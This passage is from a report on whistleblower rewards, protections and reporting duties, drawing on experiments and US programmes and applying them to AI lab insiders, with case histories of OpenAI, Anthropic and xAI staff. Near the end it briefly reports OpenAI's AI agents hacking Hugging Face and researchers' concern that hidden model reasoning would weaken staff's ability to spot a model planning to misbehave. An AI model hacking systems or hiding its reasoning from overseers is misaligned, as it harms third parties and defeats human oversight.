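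Protection after any report encouraged more people to tell the truth, but it also gave less productive employees a way to keep their jobs by filing false reports. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% without protection to 58% with it. Prosecutors gained 10 points if an investigation uncovered misconduct and lost 20 if it found nothing, so they could expect to gain from investigating only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. With protection, they could expect to lose points, but some still investigated, especially those who had behaved generously in a separate game.

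The averages imply that protection made misbehaving employers slightly less likely to be detected. An employer who misbehaved with a less productive employee faced an investigation about 75% of the time without protection and 64% with it, even though more employees told the truth. For an innocent employer, the chance of an investigation rose from about 36% to 56%. In the notation of the economic models, p fell and e rose, if e counts needless investigations instead of mistaken fines.

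Protecting employees only if their reports proved true removed most false reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend this rule, because a court may take years to confirm a report and may get it wrong. Under this rule, employers misbehaved more when the researchers let investigations miss 30% of real misconduct than when investigations were perfect.

The fine was also too small to deter a purely selfish employer, who would expect to gain from misconduct unless the chance of detection was at least 83%. Detection did not reach that rate in any version of the game. Protection might reduce misconduct more if the fine were several times the gain.

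Every report in the game looked the same to the prosecutor, whereas a real insider can often point to documents. Employees in the game also always knew whether the employer had misbehaved, as in the economic models. When nobody yet knows whether a model is dangerous, a rule that protects only people who turn out to be right would leave many careful employees unprotected.

A hotline policy that describes protections in detail can remind employees of the dangers of reporting and make them less willing to use the hotline, according to IZA World of Labor.

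Reporting may also damage working relationships. In an experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025), a manager could embezzle money from a third party while an employee watched. The employee could trigger an investigation. The two then played a trust game, in which the manager gained from cooperating only if the employee returned enough of the proceeds. In the theory behind the experiment, trustworthy employees stay silent about embezzlement to signal that the manager can rely on them. A law against dismissal does not remove this reason for silence because it cannot make a manager trust an employee.

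*Who Gets Stitches* (Sommerfeldt, 2025) examines the same problem among colleagues. Sommerfeldt hypothesizes that rewarding whistleblowers and hiding their identities can make people less willing to work together afterwards. In a small research team, everyone might wonder which colleague had spoken to the regulator.

### From students to AI staff

Participants in these games risked a few euros or dollars and received any reward the same day. Schmolke and Utikal's high reward was about eight times the cost of reporting, and Butler and colleagues' reward was twice the cost. To match even the lower ratio, a government would have to guarantee $2 million to an insider who stood to lose $1 million. Real rewards are uncertain, so the sum would have to be larger.

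In the settings where the reward worked, between 40% and 60% of employees in Butler and colleagues' experiment still stayed silent, even though the reward was twice the cost. These employees had known their manager for less than 90 minutes and would never need a reference from them. Loyalty to colleagues of several years, in a company whose mission an employee believes in, could be much harder for a reward to outweigh.

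High pay could strengthen that loyalty. Schmolke and Utikal summarise a 2016 experiment by Stikeleather on theft at work, in which better-paid employees reported more often and felt more obliged to do so. But those reports benefited the firm. When the firm is responsible for the hazard, gratitude for high pay could encourage silence.

Schmolke and Utikal, like Butler and colleagues, also designed their games so that no participant could leave the report to someone else. They asked everyone for a decision and then used only one person's. In an evaluation team of six, however, each member may hope that another will take the risk. Schmolke and Utikal call the evidence on this bystander effect mixed. In their experiments, people who reported were more likely to believe that others would. This may mean that confidence in colleagues encourages reporting, or only that people assume others think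 as they do.

Participants' personal traits don't reliably predict reporting either. Women were more willing than men to report in Feldman and Lobel's survey, but men reported more in both of Schmolke and Utikal's experiments. Since even this gender difference changes with the setting, the exact percentages from a student laboratory are unlikely to hold for engineers at an AI company. The direction of a worthwhile reward's effect is better supported, because it was the same in a neutral game about points and in most versions of a game about a law-breaking manager.

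## Records of existing reward and mandatory reporting programmes

Real reward programmes pay far more than any laboratory experiment can, but they pay slowly and to few people. The United States has run the largest programmes, so most of the field evidence comes from there.

### From a tip to a payment at the SEC

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Anyone can submit a tip, including investors and outside analysts. Company officers and compliance staff face extra restrictions, and often have to report internally and wait 120 days before they qualify. A tip becomes a payment in six steps:

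1. The whistleblower submits the tip before any authority asks them about the subject. The information has to come from their own knowledge or analysis. They sign under penalty of perjury, which punishes lies but not honest mistakes.
2. SEC staff use the tip to open an investigation or to advance an existing one.
3. The case ends with sanctions of more than $1 million.
4. The SEC publishes a notice of the case, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply for an award.
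5. Staff recommend an award or a denial, the applicant can contest it, and the SEC's commissioners issue a final order.
6. The whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects.

The law firm Silver Law Group (2026) announced that the SEC had awarded one of its clients $19.95 million after an investigation of several years ended in a settlement of more than $75 million. According to the firm, whistleblowers who want to remain anonymous must have a lawyer, and they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them. The firm takes a share of any award and charges nothing if the client doesn't receive one.

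The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency sets the percentage. If the maximum award would be no more than $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. For larger awards, it considers how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. Reporting internally first is not required but can raise the share. In 2025, the agency reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long, which weakens the incentive to delay reporting a hazard while collecting proof. It reduced four more because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Because these whistleblowers still received awards, an insider who helped to cause a problem can have a reason to report it.

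The award is a share of the money the SEC collects, which can be less than the amount it orders. If the SEC orders a firm to pay $10 million and collects $4 million, a 20% award is worth $800,000 instead of $2 million. In 2025, one whistleblower earned an award for saving staff a great deal of time but received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing. Violators' payments finance a separate fund for awards, so a large award does not reduce the agency's budget for investigations.

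### Tips and awards since 2024

The SEC awarded whistleblowers over $255 million in the fiscal year ending September 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Two people shared about $98 million of that. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) gives the latest figures and compares them with earlier years.

| Fiscal year | Tips | People given awards | Total awards | Enforcement actions |
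|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | 348 |

The number of tips overstates how many people are reporting. Two people sent more than 14,000 tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Excluding their tips, there was about one award for every 230 tips in 2024, instead of one for every 530. This would raise the expected reward for the chemical plant engineer in the earlier example from $750 to about $1,700, which is still far too little to change the engineer's decision.

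Most people who apply for an award are denied one. In 2025 the SEC denied 275 people and granted awards to 48. Some applicants had no real connection to the case, and the SEC barred five people from the programme for repeated frivolous claims, so an insider with well-documented evidence has better odds than the average applicant.

SEC whistleblower awards picked up in 2026 after a slow start. The SEC denied every claim in the first quarter, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, published by the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News. In April it made a single award of more than $50 million, about a third of the year's total, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026).

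SEC enforcement did not recover. The agency lost 17% of its staff during fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). Under new leadership, the SEC (2026) said in its delayed results for that year that it had refocused on fraud, and it criticised its earlier record-keeping cases as a misuse of resources. In fiscal 2026 it obtained orders for $1.095 billion, which Legal 500 calls a historic low. Fewer than 7% of its stand-alone cases were against public companies or their subsidiaries.

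This decline will probably reduce whistleblower awards later, because most awards in a given year come from cases that ended earlier. The money ordered in 2026 comes to about $860 million after subtracting a sum that a court treated as already paid elsewhere. Even if tips had led to all of these cases and the SEC collected every dollar, awards from them could not exceed about $258 million. The award for an insider who reports today therefore also depends on the enforcement priorities of whoever runs the agency several years from now.

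Whistleblower lawyers say that AI is leading to a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026). More tips and fewer staff would leave the agency less time to check each one.

### Private suits under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a firm that has defrauded the federal government. The person files the suit in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If the government takes over, the whistleblower receives 15–25% of the proceeds. If it declines and the whistleblower wins alone, the share is 25–30% (National Law Review, *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act*, 2025).

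The firm can owe three times the government's loss. A contractor that overcharged by $10 million could therefore pay $30 million, of which the whistleblower would receive between $4.5 million and $9 million.

A whistleblower whose tip the SEC's staff ignore can do little more, but the False Claims Act lets a whistleblower pursue a case without the government. The government can still end the case, as it did in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026). Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, brought a suit challenging the trials' scientific integrity. The government first declined to take over the suit, then stepped in to stop it, arguing that the claims lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal and also rejected Jackson's retaliation claim.

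People filed a record 1,297 private suits under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, and the Justice Department reported more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments from such suits. The government may never collect some of that money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the department's total for the Act includes a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that is still on appeal. Some of the new suits come from outsiders, and in April 2026 the department started an initiative for "data miners" who file them.

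Defendants have argued that private suits on the government's behalf are unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed, ruling that a whistleblower who brings such a suit acts as a federal officer without being properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed that decision on September 1, 2026, because a whistleblower's role ends with the case and is not a continuing position. Four other appeals courts have also upheld the suits, according to Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*.

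The Eleventh Circuit sent two other arguments, about the president's control of law enforcement, back to the Florida court. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* reports that similar appeals are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits and that at least three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about the suits. A ruling against private suits would do less damage to a programme like the SEC's, because the agency brings the case itself.

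### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press made famous.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The true share may be higher, because an employee who secretly helped a journalist would not appear in the articles.

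Dyck and colleagues compared industries to study the effect of rewards. The government pays for much of US healthcare, so employees who expose fraud there can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere, and the gap persisted after controlling for several other differences between industries. But nurses and billing clerks may also have felt more responsible for the people harmed, which is hard to control for statistically. An earlier version of the paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), found that the rewards did not increase frivolous suits.

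Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened protection for corporate whistleblowers, changed how often employees exposed fraud. Of the 17 employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

### What happened when courts raised the rewards

A comparison between industries cannot rule out every other explanation. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used a better test in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. Three appeals-court rulings made False Claims Act suits more lucrative in some parts of the country but not others, so they used more than 5,000 suits from 1994 to 2012 to compare the change in the affected districts with the change elsewhere.

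Courts in the affected districts received 6.9% more suits. The government also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, and it took over and settled larger shares of suits. The increase in settlements suggests that the additional suits had merit, whereas longer investigations alone could just mean that the cases were more confusing. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have reported internally first, contrary to the worry that external rewards discourage internal reporting.

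The average suit was still of modest quality. In an earlier version of the study, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that only 30% of the suits had settled. They also reported that half of the whistleblowers had gone to the authorities without reporting internally. This was more common at badly governed firms, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate.

Dey and colleagues then tracked up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers. More than a third said they had been fired, and only 21% described no retaliation. Yet over the following ten years, their annual income was only about $5,500 to $6,500 lower than that of similar colleagues at the same firms. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for 21 years.

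This is much more encouraging than the evidence from famous cases, but the income figures are rough. They are based on the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived, so someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The $140,000 is also an average, which a few very large awards can raise, and many whistleblowers receive no money. The losses fell mainly on rank-and-file employees, whose pay was very different from an AI researcher's.

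### Making dismissal less costly

A government can also encourage reporting without offering rewards. When a US state raises unemployment benefits, losing a job costs its workers less, whatever they think of whistleblowing. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in these benefits to study complaints about workplace safety.

Employees filed more complaints with the safety regulator after benefits rose. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the new complaints were valid. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear had kept employees silent.

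The result supports the idea that reducing L, the uncompensated loss from retaliation, can reveal real hazards. Unemployment benefits arrive soon after a dismissal, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley protection may require a long lawsuit. These benefits would barely matter to a highly paid engineer, but a fund that replaced most of a dismissed engineer's income might make a difference.

Some employees never weigh these costs. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that many do not know about whistleblower programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate. Regulators could address this by issuing press releases about successful cases.

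### Deterrence after Dodd-Frank

To measure deterrence, researchers have to estimate how much fraud the programme prevented, which is harder than counting reports.

Berger and Lee estimated that the Dodd-Frank rewards reduced the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12–22%, depending on the method, according to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. If the chance of fraud at a firm had been 10%, the rewards would have lowered it to about 8–9%.

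Lee had earlier studied state versions of the False Claims Act, which exposed a company to whistleblower suits if a state pension fund owned its shares. Because nobody can observe undetected fraud, she used models to find warning signs in company accounts, such as inflated sales or overstated inventory. Chicago Booth reports that audit fees fell by about 5% at exposed companies, perhaps because auditors thought they faced less risk. Berger and Lee found no significant change in fees after Dodd-Frank, so the federal programme lacks this supporting evidence.

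Warning signs in accounts are also an imperfect measure, since a firm that fears whistleblowers might hide its fraud better. AI safety has no comparable measure, so a government that introduced rewards for AI insiders could count tips and sanctions but would struggle to tell whether labs had become more careful.

### Who benefits from the SEC programme

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argued in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* that the SEC has in effect left much of the screening of tips to private lawyers, who choose clients for profit and face little public oversight. A disproportionate share of the award money went to clients of lawyers who used to work at the SEC and of a few firms that appear before it repeatedly. Bloomberg, in an investigation quoted by Chicago Booth, accused the SEC programme of often ignoring its own rules and hiding much of its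 work.

Experienced lawyers may accept stronger cases and present them better, so their clients could win more often even if the SEC treated everyone alike. Silver Law Group advertises that experienced counsel can make both an investigation and an award more likely. But that would still support part of Platt's point, because a person with a sound tip and no good lawyer would be at a disadvantage. The secrecy is easier to defend, since details of an award can identify the whistleblower, but the SEC could still publish how much each law firm's clients receive without naming the clients.

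Spagnolo and Nyreröd's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* reviewed the evidence on reward programmes in general and found it rather encouraging on new information, deterrence and administrative costs. That is a good answer to people who doubt that rewards work, but it does not settle whether the SEC distributes them fairly, so both Platt and the defenders could be right.

Platt's criticism matters for AI because few lawyers could judge whether a warning about a model is sound. A lawyer paid a share of the award also has no financial reason to take a case about a hazard that breaks no law, however serious.

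### Rewards for vehicle safety

Vehicle safety is closer to AI than financial fraud is, because the aim is to find a hazard before it injures more people, whereas fraud mostly involves money that has already gone missing.

Since 2015, US law has allowed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to reward employees and contractors of carmakers, suppliers and dealers who report serious safety problems. The terms resemble the SEC's, with rewards of 10–30% of the sanctions when these exceed $1 million.

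NHTSA made its first award in November 2021, to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer. In 2016 Kim had told the agency that Hyundai was not properly addressing a fault that could cause engines to seize or catch fire. Hyundai dismissed him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties that included $81 million in cash. Kim received more than $24 million, the full 30%, about five years after his report.

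The case also shows how a law can make it punishable to conceal a hazard. NHTSA had accused the companies of recalling 1.6 million vehicles too late and giving it inaccurate information about the recalls. US carmakers must tell the agency about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, so an engineer who knows of a concealed defect also knows of a violation.

One award is little evidence of how often rewards reveal defects. NHTSA completed its detailed rules only in December 2024, nine years after Congress passed the law, so Kim could not have known in 2016 how the agency would calculate his share.

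### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation's best-known reporting system does not pay the people who use it. NASA has run it since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), collecting reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The FAA wanted an independent recipient because pilots were unlikely to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

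A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details. They then remove the pilot's name and send back a receipt. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the fine or suspension when the pilot shows the receipt. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years cannot use it.

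The system has received around two million reports. That total does not measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report and many of them want the waiver. NASA also does not verify each account. The reports are most useful for finding patterns, such as a confusing runway sign that several crews misread.

This kind of immunity suits people who report their own honest mistakes. An AI engineer who had accidentally disabled a monitoring tool might use such a channel if reporting reduced their risk. It would help an engineer much less if executives had ordered the tool switched off, because that engineer would need protection from the company rather than the regulator.

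### A personal duty in nuclear power

US nuclear law penalises only senior people for staying silent about safety defects. Under a 1974 law, directors and responsible officers of firms that build, run or supply nuclear facilities must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC's rules give them two days for a first notification and 30 days for a written one. An officer who knowingly and consciously fails to notify the agency can be fined personally.

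An officer does not have to report if they actually know that the NRC has already received adequate information. This exception prevents duplicate reports, but an officer who only assumes that somebody else has reported must still do so.

Firms also have to evaluate suspected defects within set times and pass the results to a responsible officer, which makes it harder to avoid the penalty by staying ignorant. Ordinary engineers have to raise concerns through this process but do not face the fine, which falls on the people with the most power to fix the problem.

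The personal fine's effect on behaviour is difficult to isolate because nuclear plants also have permanent government inspectors on site and can lose their operating licences. Either might matter more to an executive than a fine.

### What penalties for silence produced in banking

Banks have a much broader duty to report. A US bank generally has to report a transaction of $5,000 or more within about 30 days if it suspects a crime or has reason to, and it must not tell the customer. The penalties for missing a case can be very large.

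Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 members and found that a median of 4% of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so the useful share is probably higher than 4%. Still, the volume fits Takáts's prediction that heavy penalties for silence cause defensive reporting.

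The penalties have not made every bank diligent either. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to violations of US money laundering law and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For years its automated monitoring had excluded most of its transactions, while criminal networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. A regulator could receive millions of reports and still miss a bank that was not monitoring most of its transactions.

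The nuclear duty avoids some of these problems because it applies to fewer people and to a defined kind of hazard that they know about. A rule that fined every AI employee for failing to report anything suspicious would be closer to the banking model. AI labs are too small to produce millions of reports, but a few thousand vague ones might overwhelm an office with a dozen technical staff.

### Which recipients could check what they heard

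These programmes differ greatly in how easily an authority can test a report against evidence that does not come from the person reporting.

| Programme | Independent evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rewards | Trading records, accounts and emails | Proving that someone intended to deceive |
| False Claims Act | Invoices, contracts and medical records | Deciding whether a disputed service was necessary |
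| Vehicle safety | Cars on the market, warranty claims and crash data | Finding a rare fault |
| Aviation reports | Radar and flight recordings | NASA removes names and does not verify each report |
| Nuclear notification | Components, plant logs and on-site inspectors | Judging how a rare accident would unfold |
| Bank reports | Account and payment records | Linking unusual payments to a crime |

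Vehicle safety offers the most direct test. NHTSA could have bought one of Hyundai's cars and taken the engine apart without asking the company. A regulator can similarly test a released AI model, although the lab may change the model or limit what outsiders can do with it. But the regulator cannot buy a model that the lab uses only internally.

The nuclear arrangement is a closer match for those models because the NRC's inspectors work inside the plant and can examine the suspect component themselves. An AI regulator would need similar access to models, test logs and technical staff to confirm many of the reports prompted by rewards or a duty to report.

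## Cases of insiders who spoke up, in AI labs and elsewhere

Programme records show how many people reported wrongdoing but contain little about how they decided to. Beri and Baker tried to reconstruct that decision for the 30 whistleblowers they studied, and since 2024 a growing number of AI lab insiders have publicly explained their own decisions.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. For each one, they typically spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic articles. They filled in 58 fields per case, such as the person's motives and what happened to them afterwards. They left a field open when the evidence for it was weak, which is why many of their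 results, such as the 57–67% who suffered retaliation, are ranges.

At least 26 people (87%) had a moral motive, ten (33%) seem to have held a grudge, and eight (27%) had a financial motive. The financial motives included hopes of an outside payment or of a gain within the person's own organisation, such as an auditor might expect for uncovering fraud. Only one person, Harry Markopolos, may have been motivated by money alone. He reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud but had never worked for Madoff.

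Whistleblowers have a reason to present their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and by looking at colleagues who knew the same facts and stayed silent. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act and could expect a share of the proceeds. These whistleblowers still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, though their answers were also self-reported.

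Between 20% and 30% of the 30 whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

The sample has a serious selection problem, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only well-known whistleblowers whose reports eventually succeeded. Suppose 100 people know of some wrongdoing. Twenty have a strong moral motive to report it, and ten of them do. The other 80 mostly worry about their jobs, and only two of them report it. Ten of the 12 whistleblowers (83%) then have a strong moral motive, compared with 20% of everyone who knew. A reward might have persuaded many of the 78 who worried about their jobs and stayed silent, but a study of whistleblowers would not include them.

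Selection also distorts the finding that half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported outside their organisation and at least 83% eventually did so. The lists leave out most internal reports that worked, because whistleblowers don't become famous when a manager quietly fixes the problem. The lists probably leave out most anonymous whistleblowers too. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

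Few of the 30 could have claimed a reward. Three sued under the False Claims Act, two of them successfully, and a fourth filed a complaint about retaliation. The 27% with a financial motive is therefore a poor guide to how many people would respond if an AI regulator offered money.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, working on governance and forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety". Altman said he agreed, but little changed, according to Kokotajlo's account in Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024.

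OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would bar them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, although the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth and news outlets valued it at $1.7–2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI but was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

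Kokotajlo's comments drew wide attention, and on 17 May 2024 Vox published an investigation of the agreements. Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let the company take back equity. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Kokotajlo's refusal may therefore have cost him no money in the end, but he could not have known that when he refused.

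OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017. More than 500 people may have signed them, according to an estimate posted on the online forum LessWrong. Kokotajlo is the first person known to have refused. Many of those who signed probably had nothing to disclose, but the company kept the terms themselves out of public view for about seven years.

William Saunders, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in February 2024, did sign its non-disparagement agreement, to keep the right to sell his equity. He spoke out that June anyway. Although OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, he told TIME, in *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections*, that he might still never be able to access equity worth millions of dollars. OpenAI's assurance did not stop other labs from proposing similar contracts, as Bullock and Arnold point out. Anthropic had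 used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. It began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones.

### An open letter and a complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024).

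The letter warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. It asked labs to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. It did not accuse any lab of breaking a particular law, so authorities had little to investigate. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Google declined to comment.

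The named signatories have mostly done well since, and criticising the industry in public did not shut them out of it. Saunders and another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. But labs compete to hire researchers like these, and the signatories had only signed a general warning. An employee who gave a regulator evidence against a lab might find it harder to get a job at another one.

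In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC, alleging that the company's agreements illegally prevented employees from warning regulators. OpenAI had abandoned the most controversial terms before the filing. Unlike the letter, the complaint was a tip, and the SEC could check much of it by reading the contracts. Five US senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month, and Senator Chuck Grassley followed in August with questions about possible SEC investigations. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI is known to have disclosed any action on the complaint.

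AIWI credits the affair with influencing several bills, including the whistleblower provisions of a 2025 California law. The expert report that preceded that law refers to the letter. But AIWI says elsewhere that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and policy is unknown.

### Dismissals with disputed reasons

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very capable future AI, in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two months later, he said he had written a memo saying the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said he received a warning for sending it to members of the board. OpenAI said it dismissed him for a leak. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after checking it for sensitive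 material. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team, in January 2026. She had told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company also said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*.

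An outsider cannot settle this dispute from the timing alone. An executive who objects to a product may also have mistreated a colleague, and a company may use a real complaint as a pretext for removing a critic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the difficulty of proving retaliation in such a case itself sends a message to everyone still at the company.

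Devin Kim, an engineer who joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in June 2026. He claims that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposals for safety measures on the chatbot Grok and dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. He also alleges that xAI's neglect of safety virtually guaranteed that it would break the law, a much broader claim than a report of one violation. The companies did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

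### A resignation without a violation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and announced it on X, in posts that reached more than 100 million people. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI.

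He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that competition would force it to do so in future. He no longer believed that any company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or an agreement to slow down. He offered no evidence of a violation, so an authority that pays for such evidence would not have paid him.

Anthropic did not immediately comment, but some of its staff spoke publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, but stressed that current models pose relatively little risk. *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties responded with concern. Within weeks, both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had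 endorsed the idea of slowing frontier research. Coxon's resignation probably contributed, but other events may have too. OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face in July, and more than a thousand lab employees had already signed a petition for a slowdown.

### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. They had raised concerns internally that new model designs would hide more of a model's reasoning. Current models write out much of their reasoning, which helps staff notice when a model plans to misbehave.

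Balesni spoke with a board member and a senior executive about a proposal to avoid such designs. He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

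In September, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher. OpenAI dismissed the three a week later, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak, which Greenblatt denies. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information.

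The two sides also disagree about the reasons:

| | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as the reason | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake |

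According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said it had found a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter left out. It did not describe the breach, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation.

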